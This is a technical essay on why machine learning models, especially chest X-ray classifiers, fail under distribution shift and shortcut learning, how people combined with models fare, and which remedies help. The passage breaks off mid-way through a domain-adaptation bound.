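# Why machine learning systems fail outside their training distribution, and what changes when people are combined with them

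## Training distributions, brittleness and metahuman systems

In machine learning, developers fit the rules for a task to examples instead of writing them by hand. For instance, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays starts as a general-purpose function with millions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm tunes those numbers until the function's outputs agree with the diagnoses attached to a large set of past films. The resulting program can be accurate on similar films and still do badly at another hospital. It is often used alongside a radiologist, who may also read the film, take over the hard cases or monitor the results. We therefore need to know both why learned systems fail when conditions change and whether the people around them stop those failures, let them through or add new ones.

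### What training controls

Call the film $x$, the right answer $y$ and the model $f$, so that $f(x)$ is the model's answer. A loss function $l$ puts a number on each mistake; the simplest one is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts $f$ to make the average loss over $n$ examples small:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(x_i, y_i, f(x_i))$$

A hospital has no use for a low average on old films. It wants few errors on future patients, and to get from one to the other statisticians make an assumption: all cases, past and future, come independently from a single probability distribution $P$, which fixes what sorts of film turn up, how often, and with what answers. This $P$ is the training distribution. With $p$ for its density, the expected error of the model is

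$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,l(x,y,f(x))\,] = \iint l(x,y,f(x))\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that nobody can compute this because $P$ is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation instead minimises the average over the training examples. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as empirical risk minimisation over sets of neural networks, and acknowledges in a footnote that the independence assumption typically fails in practice.

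The average error on the training examples understates the model's true error, because the algorithm chose $f$ to make that average low. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on them, measuring its error there is a problem of estimating a mean, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. For a true error rate $R$ and $n$ test examples, the typical sampling error of that mean is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. If a model gets 5% of 10,000 test films wrong, its true error rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%.

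That is a good guarantee, but it is a guarantee about $P$. Test examples almost always come at random from the same pool as the training examples, as Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, observes. Now suppose the films in actual use come from a different distribution $Q$, with density $q$:

$$R_Q(f) = \iint l(x,y,f(x))\,q(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

The model and the loss are the same, but the loss is now weighted by $q$ instead of $p$. Training reduced the loss where $p$ was large. Where $p$ was zero, the outputs of $f$ did not affect the training loss, so they are whatever the fitting procedure happened to produce. If $q$ puts most of its weight on that region, the error can be anything between 0 and 1.

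A model can fail even when its inputs stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a deliberately absurd example in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat, but the pictures don't change. With two classes and the 0-or-1 loss, $R_Q = 1 - R_P$, where $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the error rates before and after the swap. A 5% error rate therefore becomes 95%, and no number of new unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) conclude in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if the mismatch between training and use is unrestricted, performance in use can be "arbitrarily poor".

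Any guarantee about $Q$ requires an assumption that relates it to $P$. The most obvious assumption is that the two are close. If $Q$ differs from $P$ only in that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved, the error rate can rise by at most $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ can be large even when the change looks small to a person. If a new scanner makes every film slightly brighter, a radiologist would hardly notice the difference, yet the old scanner would almost never have produced such films. Then $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, and the bound allows almost any error rate.

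### Four ways for conditions to change

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, made the hospital comparison with real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources, which were Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on most of the Mount Sinai and NIH films, and kept the films from a fifth of the patients at each of those two places, along with all the Indiana films, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new films from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on films from the NIH. The network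 trained at the NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 on films from Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana films than on new films from the hospital where it was trained, but only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop.

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases a system encounters in use. Several kinds of shift probably occurred between these hospitals, and it is useful to distinguish them because their remedies have little in common.

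Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47, so the films differ even if a given film means the same thing in both places. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. In principle it is harmless, because a model that has the right answer for every $x$ stays right however often each $x$ turns up. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives an example in which a flexible curve carries over well to a new range of inputs, while a straight line can benefit from refitting. The usual way to refit is to weight each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the distribution of inputs in the new setting, so that cases more common there count for more. If $p(x)$ is zero, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to, which is why Castro and colleagues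 offer no guarantee for variation missing from the training data. They classify new scanners and imaging protocols separately, as acquisition shift, because these change the image but not the anatomy.

The frequency of the disease can change too. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. If sick and healthy films each look the same as before and only the proportions differ, this is label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine, and Bayes' rule repairs it without retraining. Take a film to which a well-calibrated Mount Sinai model gives a 50% chance of pneumonia. Moving to the NIH multiplies the odds by

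$$\frac{0.012/0.988}{0.342/0.658} \approx 0.023$$

and the 50% becomes about 2%. Left uncorrected, the model would raise a great many false alarms. But the correction keeps the films in the same order, and the AUC depends only on order within the mix of sick and healthy films, so a pure change in prevalence at the new hospital cannot lower it. The drop from 0.802 to 0.717 must have come from something else. (Prevalence can do harm by a less direct route, if it gives the network a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not when conditions change.)

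In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same film calls for a different answer. Castro and colleagues mention hospitals that use different grading scales, or where trainees label the films in one place and senior radiologists in another. "Pneumonia" may also have meant slightly different things in Zech and colleagues' three datasets. Curators labelled the Indiana films by hand from the written reports, a proprietary text-processing system labelled the NIH films, and a different program, fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports, labelled the Mount Sinai films. Part of the measured loss could therefore be disagreement about labels. Medicine itself also changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) lists the emergence of new diseases among the causes of drift, and a shadow on the lung that pointed to bacterial pneumonia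 in 2019 could well have pointed to COVID-19 a year later. Castro and colleagues see no clean statistical fix for concept shift, and someone may have to label the films again.

A working hospital can partly tell these shifts apart. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) first tests whether new images differ from the old ones, then estimates disease prevalence in the new set, adjusts for it and tests again. If the difference disappears, prevalence explains it. If it persists, the images themselves have changed, and comparing the model's outputs shows whether prevalence has changed as well. The method does not cover concept shift because, as in the cats and dogs example, there may be nothing to detect without the new correct labels.

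In all of this $Q$ was an accident. It can also be somebody's choice. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes spammers who write new kinds of message once a filter has caught the old ones, and imagines a lender whose model has linked Oxford shoes with repayment, after which every applicant turns up in Oxfords. For the X-ray reader, suppose a clinic earns more when the diagnosis is pneumonia and can edit films before the model reads them. An input altered on purpose like this, usually only slightly, is an adversarial example. If $A(x)$ is the set of edits the clinic could get away with, the loss on a patient becomes

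$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; l(x', y, f(x'))$$

and the maximum makes a great difference. Under an accidental shift, a mistake that only one film in a million triggers costs almost nothing. An opponent who has found that film can use it every time.

### Brittleness

A system is brittle if it performs much worse after a change that looks small or harmless to a person, often without warning. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, applied the word to hand-written expert systems, which were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually did not detect their own limits. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used it for software given problems its builders had not foreseen.

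It is debatable whether neural networks are brittle. Lohn took the word to mean that a component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and doubted that either was true of neural networks. The best image classifiers of 2020 still got more than one in a hundred images wrong on their own test distribution, far too many for most safety-critical uses. Outside that distribution, their accuracy declined smoothly, at a rate sometimes comparable to people's.

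The first objection is fair, since a model can be unreliable even before anything has shifted. The second is about averages. Accuracy averaged over thousands of images can follow a smooth curve even if the model's answer on each image flips from right to wrong at a definite point. For a doctor who receives one of those answers, the failure is sudden. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to brittleness. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 12 language models under changes of context. Brittleness rates averaged 32.4% on safety-related decisions and 15.1% on commonsense questions, and models that scored well on the unchanged safety questions were not reliably less brittle.

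### People and learning machines together

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. If a physician entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, and the patient would most likely die long before the course was over. Yet McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limits. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. On this view, the physician and the program should be judged together.

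Lyytinen, Nickerson and King (2021), in *Metahuman systems = humans + machines that learn*, call such a combination a metahuman system when the machine learns as well. They describe it as a social and technical arrangement in which human and machine learning together produce capabilities that belong to the whole. They identify four functions that an organisation needs to run one properly: delegating, monitoring, cultivating and reflecting. In a radiology department, delegating might mean deciding which films the model reads, and monitoring might mean tracking how well it reads them. Cultivating could include improving the model and training the staff, and reflecting could include asking whether the whole arrangement still makes sense.

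A case from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how people can monitor a model and intervene when it causes problems. The University of Michigan was using the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. This does not establish that the model had become less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* raises distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and beds are short.

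Lyytinen and colleagues write about how to design organisations, what goals to give them, and what information systems researchers should study next. Their four functions are a reasonable list of jobs that somebody has to do, but they do not show that people combined with a model can withstand a distribution shift that the model alone cannot. Evidence of that has to come from other research, chiefly robustness tests of models and experiments in which people work with and without a model.

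Those experiments combine people and machines in quite different ways, which the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues at length that the metaphor obscures this variety exactly where it matters. It is more useful to ask who sees the case and who acts last.

In the first arrangement, a person decides with a model's advice. The radiologist looks at the film $x$ and the model's answer $f(x)$, then gives a diagnosis. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) formalises this as two decision-makers doing the same task on the same cases, with the person meant to block dangerous actions. A model error gets through when the person accepts it, which is called over-reliance. Advice can also create errors when a radiologist who would have been right alone accepts the model's wrong answer.

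Alternatively, a deferral rule can let the model decide most cases itself and hand the rest to the radiologist. The radiologist never sees the films that the model keeps, so human skill can't catch the model's errors on them. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) adds that such a system can at best sum the abilities of its members, because the rule chooses between them and does little to combine their judgement.

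In other systems, the model's decision takes effect unless a human supervisor steps in, so an error gets through if the supervisor misses it or reacts too late. Some systems also use people's corrections to retrain the model. *Humanwashing* accepts that this is a loop, but says it is a learning loop that nobody designed to provide oversight.

### What counts as an improvement

Any of these arrangements can be judged by whether the combined system performs better than the model alone and whether it performs at least as well as the unaided person.

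A hypothetical example shows why the combined performance of a person and a model should be compared with that of each alone. At the hospital that supplied the training data, a radiologist reads 80% of films correctly, the model 90% and the two together 88%. At a second hospital with a new scanner, the radiologist still gets 80%, but the model falls to 60% and the pair to 70%. Comparing the pair only with the model shows a ten-point gain at the second hospital, even though the radiologist would have done better without the model. Comparing the pair only with the radiologist shows an eight-point gain at the first hospital, but misses that the model did better alone. The passed-on share is the proportion of the increase in model error that carries through to the combined decisions. Here it is 60%, because the model's error rate rose by 30 points and the pair's by 18.

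Combinations of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. It calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both the person and the AI alone "human-AI synergy".

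Results varied enormously across the experiments behind these averages, partly with the relative strength of the AI and the person. In the 2026 data, combinations beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. A distribution shift that harms the model but not the person can move a system from the first situation to the second. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this finding is exploratory, and it compares different experiments, not the same team before and after a change. It also rests on only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included a measurement of the AI working alone.

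## Finding out what a model relies on

Whether a distribution shift harms a model depends on which features the model uses. A network that detects pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs may still work at a new hospital, but one that relies on how a particular ward positions its patients probably won't. Both can score the same on X-rays from the old hospital, so the people responsible for the system need another way to find out which one they have.

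### Why training favours shortcuts

Training reduces a loss that depends on the model's answers, not on how the model reached them, so any feature that tends to go with the right answer in the training examples will help. When several features would work, neural networks tend to learn the simplest first, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) points out that this bias helps explain why very large networks generalise instead of fitting noise, but that it can also keep them from learning a correct but complicated rule.

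Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, using images in which the digit's colour served as a shortcut. The network learned to use colour quickly and relied mainly on shape only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the preference for colour even though the noise contained no information about the answer, presumably because noise obscures shape more than colour. Using fewer examples in each training step weakened the preference.

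### A shortcut that beats a perfect rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a problem simple enough to follow mathematically from the first step of training to the last. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all of them $+1$ or $-1$. The right answer is

$$y = -x_1x_2$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two inputs differ and $-1$ when they are the same. This is the exclusive-or function. The third input, $x_3$, agrees with $y$ in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples, where $\lambda$ is less than a half, and the remaining inputs are random. A model could be right every time by combining $x_1$ and $x_2$. It could also copy $x_3$ and be wrong in a share $\lambda$ of cases.

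What makes the true rule hard to find is that neither of its inputs is any use alone. Whatever $x_1$ is, $y$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the same goes for $x_2$. In terms of averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[y x_1] = \mathbb{E}[y x_2] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y x_3] = 1-2\lambda$$

and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the last of these is 0.8.

The network has two layers. Each of its $p$ neurons has a vector of input weights $w_j$ and a single output weight $a_j$, and the sign of

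$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

is the network's answer. Training starts from small random weights of size $\theta$. At each step it takes a fresh batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. This is stochastic gradient descent, the SGD of the title.

At first the outputs are close to zero and all examples pull on the weights about equally hard. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on the two build each other up, because the pull on a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight and vice versa. If $w$ is the size of the weight on $x_3$, its increase in one step is, up to a constant factor,

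$$\eta\,(w + \theta)$$

which is exponential growth. The combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the true rule needs also grows exponentially, but the extra push that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs that is a factor of 100. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply $x_3$ on almost every example.

The true feature could still catch up later, if the examples kept pulling as hard as before. They don't. Where $x_3$ agrees with $y$, the network is now right by some margin $m$, and where it disagrees the network is wrong by about the same margin. Under the logistic loss used in the analysis, an example that the network gets right by a margin $m$ pulls with a strength proportional to

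$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 when $m=0$ and 0.007 when $m=5$. The examples the network gets wrong still affect training at almost full strength, but there are few of them. So as the shortcut grows, it removes most of the training signal that would have taught the network the true rule.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this can last throughout training. For large $d$, some constant $C$ and suitable settings of the learning rate, initial weights, network width and batch size, after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps the network is very probably right on nearly all the examples where $x_3$ agrees with $y$ (accuracy at least $1-d^{-C}$) and wrong on nearly all the rest (accuracy at most $d^{-C}$). Their proof builds on an earlier one, which showed that the same kind of network learns exclusive-or in about that many steps when there is no shortcut. So the network is large enough for the true rule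 and has enough examples to learn it, yet it relies on the shortcut, which is less accurate.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model that has learned only $x_3$ is right 90% of the time on the training distribution, and it would score the same on a held-out test set. If $x_3$ becomes unrelated to $y$, the model's accuracy drops to 50%. If the correlation reverses and $x_3$ agrees with $y$ in only 10% of cases, accuracy is 10%, much worse than guessing. A model that combined $x_1$ and $x_2$ would score 100% under all three conditions.

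The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows, so it does not cover a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1. Under this requirement, there are hardly any counterexamples to the shortcut in the limit. The theorem also concerns a two-layer network and artificial data, a setting very different from chest X-rays.

With a fixed share of counterexamples the outcome may well be different, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose again that $\lambda = 0.1$, and that the margin has grown to $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The 90% of examples that the network gets right now pull with strength 0.1 each, and the 10% that it gets wrong pull with strength 0.9. On the weight for $x_3$ these forces are equal and opposite, so the shortcut stops growing. But both groups pull towards the true feature, which goes on growing. In an idealised calculation for a single neuron, LaBonte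 and Muthukumar find that it eventually overtakes the shortcut, growing at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.40 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda=0.01$, so making counterexamples ten times rarer slows the true feature by a factor of about four.

They regard this evidence as preliminary, and their simulations of a small network with 100 inputs are preliminary too. In one run with $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut dominated and the true feature remained heavily suppressed. With a larger $\lambda$, several neurons learned the true feature at around step 500 and the network began to classify both groups correctly, although other neurons still relied on the shortcut.

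### Equal scores, different models

A held-out test set could not have exposed the shortcut in that problem, because it contains the same 90% correlation as the training set. Models that have learned different things can also get the same score on a held-out test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave quite differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable.

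In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A copy one standard deviation above the average would get about 22% of the pixelated images right, and a copy one standard deviation below it about 17%, but a buyer could not have used their ordinary test scores to tell which was which.

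Pixelated images almost never occur in the training distribution, so the random seed, not the training data, determined how each copy treated them.

D'Amour and colleagues also stress-tested models on retinal photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera and on skin conditions across different skin types, and they tested a language model's use of gender as a shortcut. Some tests score subgroups separately, and others change one part of an input while keeping the rest fixed. Both methods are useful for finding out what a particular model relies on.

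### Scoring subgroups separately

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues contains a good example of a shortcut that only a breakdown by subgroup reveals. Besides the two single-hospital networks, they trained one on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC on new films from the same two places was 0.931, far higher than either single-hospital network had scored on films from its own hospital, so pooling the data appeared to have worked very well.

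Within Mount Sinai, however, the pooled network scored 0.805, and within the NIH it scored 0.733. The single-hospital networks had scored 0.802 and 0.750 there, so the pooled network was hardly better at telling sick from healthy patients at Mount Sinai and slightly worse at the NIH. The improvement came from comparisons between hospitals. Because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai, nearly three quarters of the sick-healthy pairs behind the joint AUC had the sick film from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the films by hospital alone, and obtained an AUC of 0.861.

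A network trained to identify which hospital a film came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. The films therefore contain information about the hospital, but a pneumonia model might not use it. The test of whether it does used five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

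| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new films from both hospitals | AUC on films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, its scores improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana scores seem to fall, but there were so few pneumonia cases there that the scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way. I would trust the rise in the third column much more than the fall in the fourth.

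Scoring subgroups works only if somebody knows which subgroups to score. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell films taken on the wards from films taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The rate of pneumonia was 41.1% on portable films from the wards and 32.8% on those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the films by hand.

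### Changing one feature at a time

If a suspected shortcut is visible in the image, a tester can alter it and see whether the output changes. The best-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that these networks were recognising where the X-rays came from. Developers had often taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

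To find out, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of the same kind, each on one of two datasets. In the first, the COVID-19 films came from an online collection assembled largely from scientific publications, and the comparison films, of patients who were healthy or had other illnesses, came from the NIH. The second combined two collections from a single region, published by the same research team, and the researchers had expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. Each network had an AUC of about 0.99 on new films from its own dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other. Simpler networks did no better, so excessive complexity is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in the labels' meaning could not explain it.

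They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the film and the letters technicians place on it to mark the patient's left or right side. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers edited the films. When they replaced the marker on a COVID-19 film with one from a film without COVID-19, the network's estimated odds of the disease fell by a factor of almost 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the film, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the estimated odds.

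Despite the factor of 280, the network still gave COVID-19 a probability of about 99% after the swap, because it had been so confident before. The marker was one influence among several. This is a general problem with testing features one at a time, since removing an obvious shortcut may leave many others. When Zech and colleagues divided films from the NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers would not have hidden where the films came from.

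Oh and colleagues used a version of the method that alters a whole image, and found a failure they could not have inferred from test scores. They imaged slices of prostate tissue with infrared light at ten wavelengths, which records the tissue's chemistry, then stained and photographed the same slices in the usual way. They trained identical networks to find tumours in each kind of image. The infrared images contain more information, but the network trained on them was right on only 76.4% of test images, compared with 83.9% for the network trained on stained images. When the researchers converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones and trained on those, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images had enough information for nearly the same accuracy as the stained ones.

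The researchers then distorted colour, texture and shape in turn and measured how much the outputs changed. For the stained images, each of the three accounted for more than 20% of the total effect. For the infrared images, "colour", meaning the mix of wavelengths, accounted for 79% and texture for 1%. When they averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum and trained again, test accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the image network had learned to do little more than read an average colour. That colour is a partly valid sign of cancer, unlike a marker on an X-ray, so this is simplicity bias without an outright false clue. Relying on it is still dangerous, because a small tumour barely changes the average, and the infrared network was much worse at finding small tumours.

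Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they have a model to test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 X-rays in a dataset from the rest, the property is a potential shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast as potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset put together by computer scientists, but detected none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts based on properties that nobody tested.

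### Comparing retrained copies

Retraining a model with different random seeds and checking where the copies disagree does not require suspecting a particular feature beforehand. If several copies have the same test score but disagree on films from a new scanner, the training data did not determine how to read those films, and the hospital should not rely on whichever copy it bought. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues took a precaution of this sort, building and examining hundreds of variants because chance in training can lead to different models.

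Agreement between the copies is much less informative, because retraining detects only what the training data leaves undetermined. In the exclusive-or problem with a very strong shortcut, very little is undetermined, and nearly every training run produces a network that copies $x_3$. Fifty such networks would agree almost perfectly and would all fail together when the correlation reversed.

DeGrave and colleagues point out that a test at another hospital has a similar weakness. Suppose that men have COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, and that the network can tell a patient's sex from the X-ray. Part of its score at the second hospital would then come from recognising men. Testing elsewhere can show that a model relies on something specific to the first hospital, but a good score does not prove that it relies on signs of the disease.

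### Remedies

Once a tester has found a shortcut, an obvious response is to collect more varied data. Zech and colleagues' pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained at one hospital. With so few cases the difference could be luck, but it doesn't suggest that the second hospital's films did any harm, even though the pooled network is sometimes taken as evidence against collecting varied data. Pooling did make the test score on films from the training hospitals far too optimistic. Their experiment with equal rates of pneumonia shows that it is useful to have films from several sources, with the disease about equally common in each. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly concludes from earlier work that more data does not necessarily cure shortcuts, but better labelled and less biased data can reduce them.

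If new data is too expensive, developers can give more weight to the counterexamples they already have. In the exclusive-or problem with $\lambda=0.1$, counting each counterexample nine times makes the weighted correlation between $x_3$ and $y$ exactly zero. However, uneven weights reduce precision. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 10,000 examples weighted to remove the correlation give about as much precision as 3,600 equally weighted ones, or about 400 if $\lambda=0.01$. When $\lambda$ is zero, as in the datasets that took all their COVID-19 films from one source, there are no counterexamples to reweight.

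Reweighting also requires knowing which examples are the counterexamples. Just Train Twice avoids this requirement by training a model briefly, treating its mistakes as likely counterexamples, and training a second model with extra weight on them. The method depends on the first model having learned the shortcut and little else. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis gives some support to this assumption, on the condition that the first model trains long enough to learn the shortcut. Otherwise, its mistakes will be more or less arbitrary. In medical data, films with wrong labels will also look like mistakes, so the second model will give them extra weight too.

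Another family of methods retrains only the network's last layer, on data where the shortcut no longer works. This takes little compute and relatively few examples, but it depends on the network having already learned the true feature and merely giving it too little weight. That was the case in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger $\lambda$, since separate groups of neurons handled the shortcut and the true rule. Under the conditions of their theorem, the true feature barely develops, so the last layer would have almost nothing to use.

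Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied the same question in deeper networks. In one experiment, they faded a small digit into the corner of each photograph. The digit matched the photograph's category in 15 out of 16 images or in 127 out of 128. They trained some layers on these images and others on clean ones, in parallel, to measure how much each part of the network contributed to the errors. No single part was responsible. The early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, and the later ones mostly lost the features that would have worked on clean images. A new last layer cannot recover what earlier layers have lost. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers have to suit the dataset and the type of network, and they doubt that a general one can be found.

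The most ambitious approach is to look for features whose relation to the answer is the same everywhere. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals, and penalises the model for doing better in some than in others. One version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\,[R_e(f)]$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a shortcut is right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another, a model that uses it has unequal losses and pays for them. A feature that works equally well at both costs nothing extra.

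Some shortcuts are equally strong in every environment, and the penalty cannot detect them. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube, so a network may learn to look for tubes. That would work at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would fail on patients who have no tube yet, who most need the diagnosis. Whether the tube counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. Li and colleagues note that some researchers define shortcuts by their failure under distribution shift and others by the lack of a causal link with the answer. (A third group defines them as features that tiny perturbations can flip, which the section on attackers covers.) A penalty on differences between hospitals addresses shortcuts of the first kind and can miss those of the second.

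Oh and colleagues compared many of these remedies on their infrared images, where the untreated network was right 76.4% of the time. Randomly altering the colours during training raised this to 79.7%, V-REx to 79.1% and Just Train Twice to 80.4%. All of these were below the 83.2% achieved with the artificial stained images, but each figure is uncertain by five to seven points either way, so the ranking among them means little. The researchers suggest that the methods struggled because colour was partly a valid clue, so suppressing it also removed useful information. The methods might do better against a clue that is wholly irrelevant, like the marker on an X-ray.

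Changing the input helped more than changing the training rule. A network reached 84.7% when it received both the infrared images and their artificially stained versions and combined them at a late stage. The conversion required matching stained slides of the same tissue, which few other applications will have, and the comparison covers one task in one organ. The researchers could choose this remedy only because they had first distorted one cue at a time and found that the network barely used texture.

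## Measuring how far accuracy falls when conditions change

Even if a hospital knows roughly what its pneumonia model relies on, it still has to find out how many more mistakes the model will make on X-rays from other places. Learning theory can give an upper bound on that number, but the bound is usually so high that a radiologist would learn far more by labelling a few hundred of the new X-rays.

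### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that training could have produced, for example every possible setting of one network's weights. For any model $f$ in that set,

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + D(P,Q) + J$$

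As before, $R_P(f)$ is the error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates, and $R_Q(f)$ is the error rate in use.

The distance $D(P,Q)$ measures how differently the models in $\mathcal{H}$ can behave in the two places:

$$D(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{P}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{Q}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

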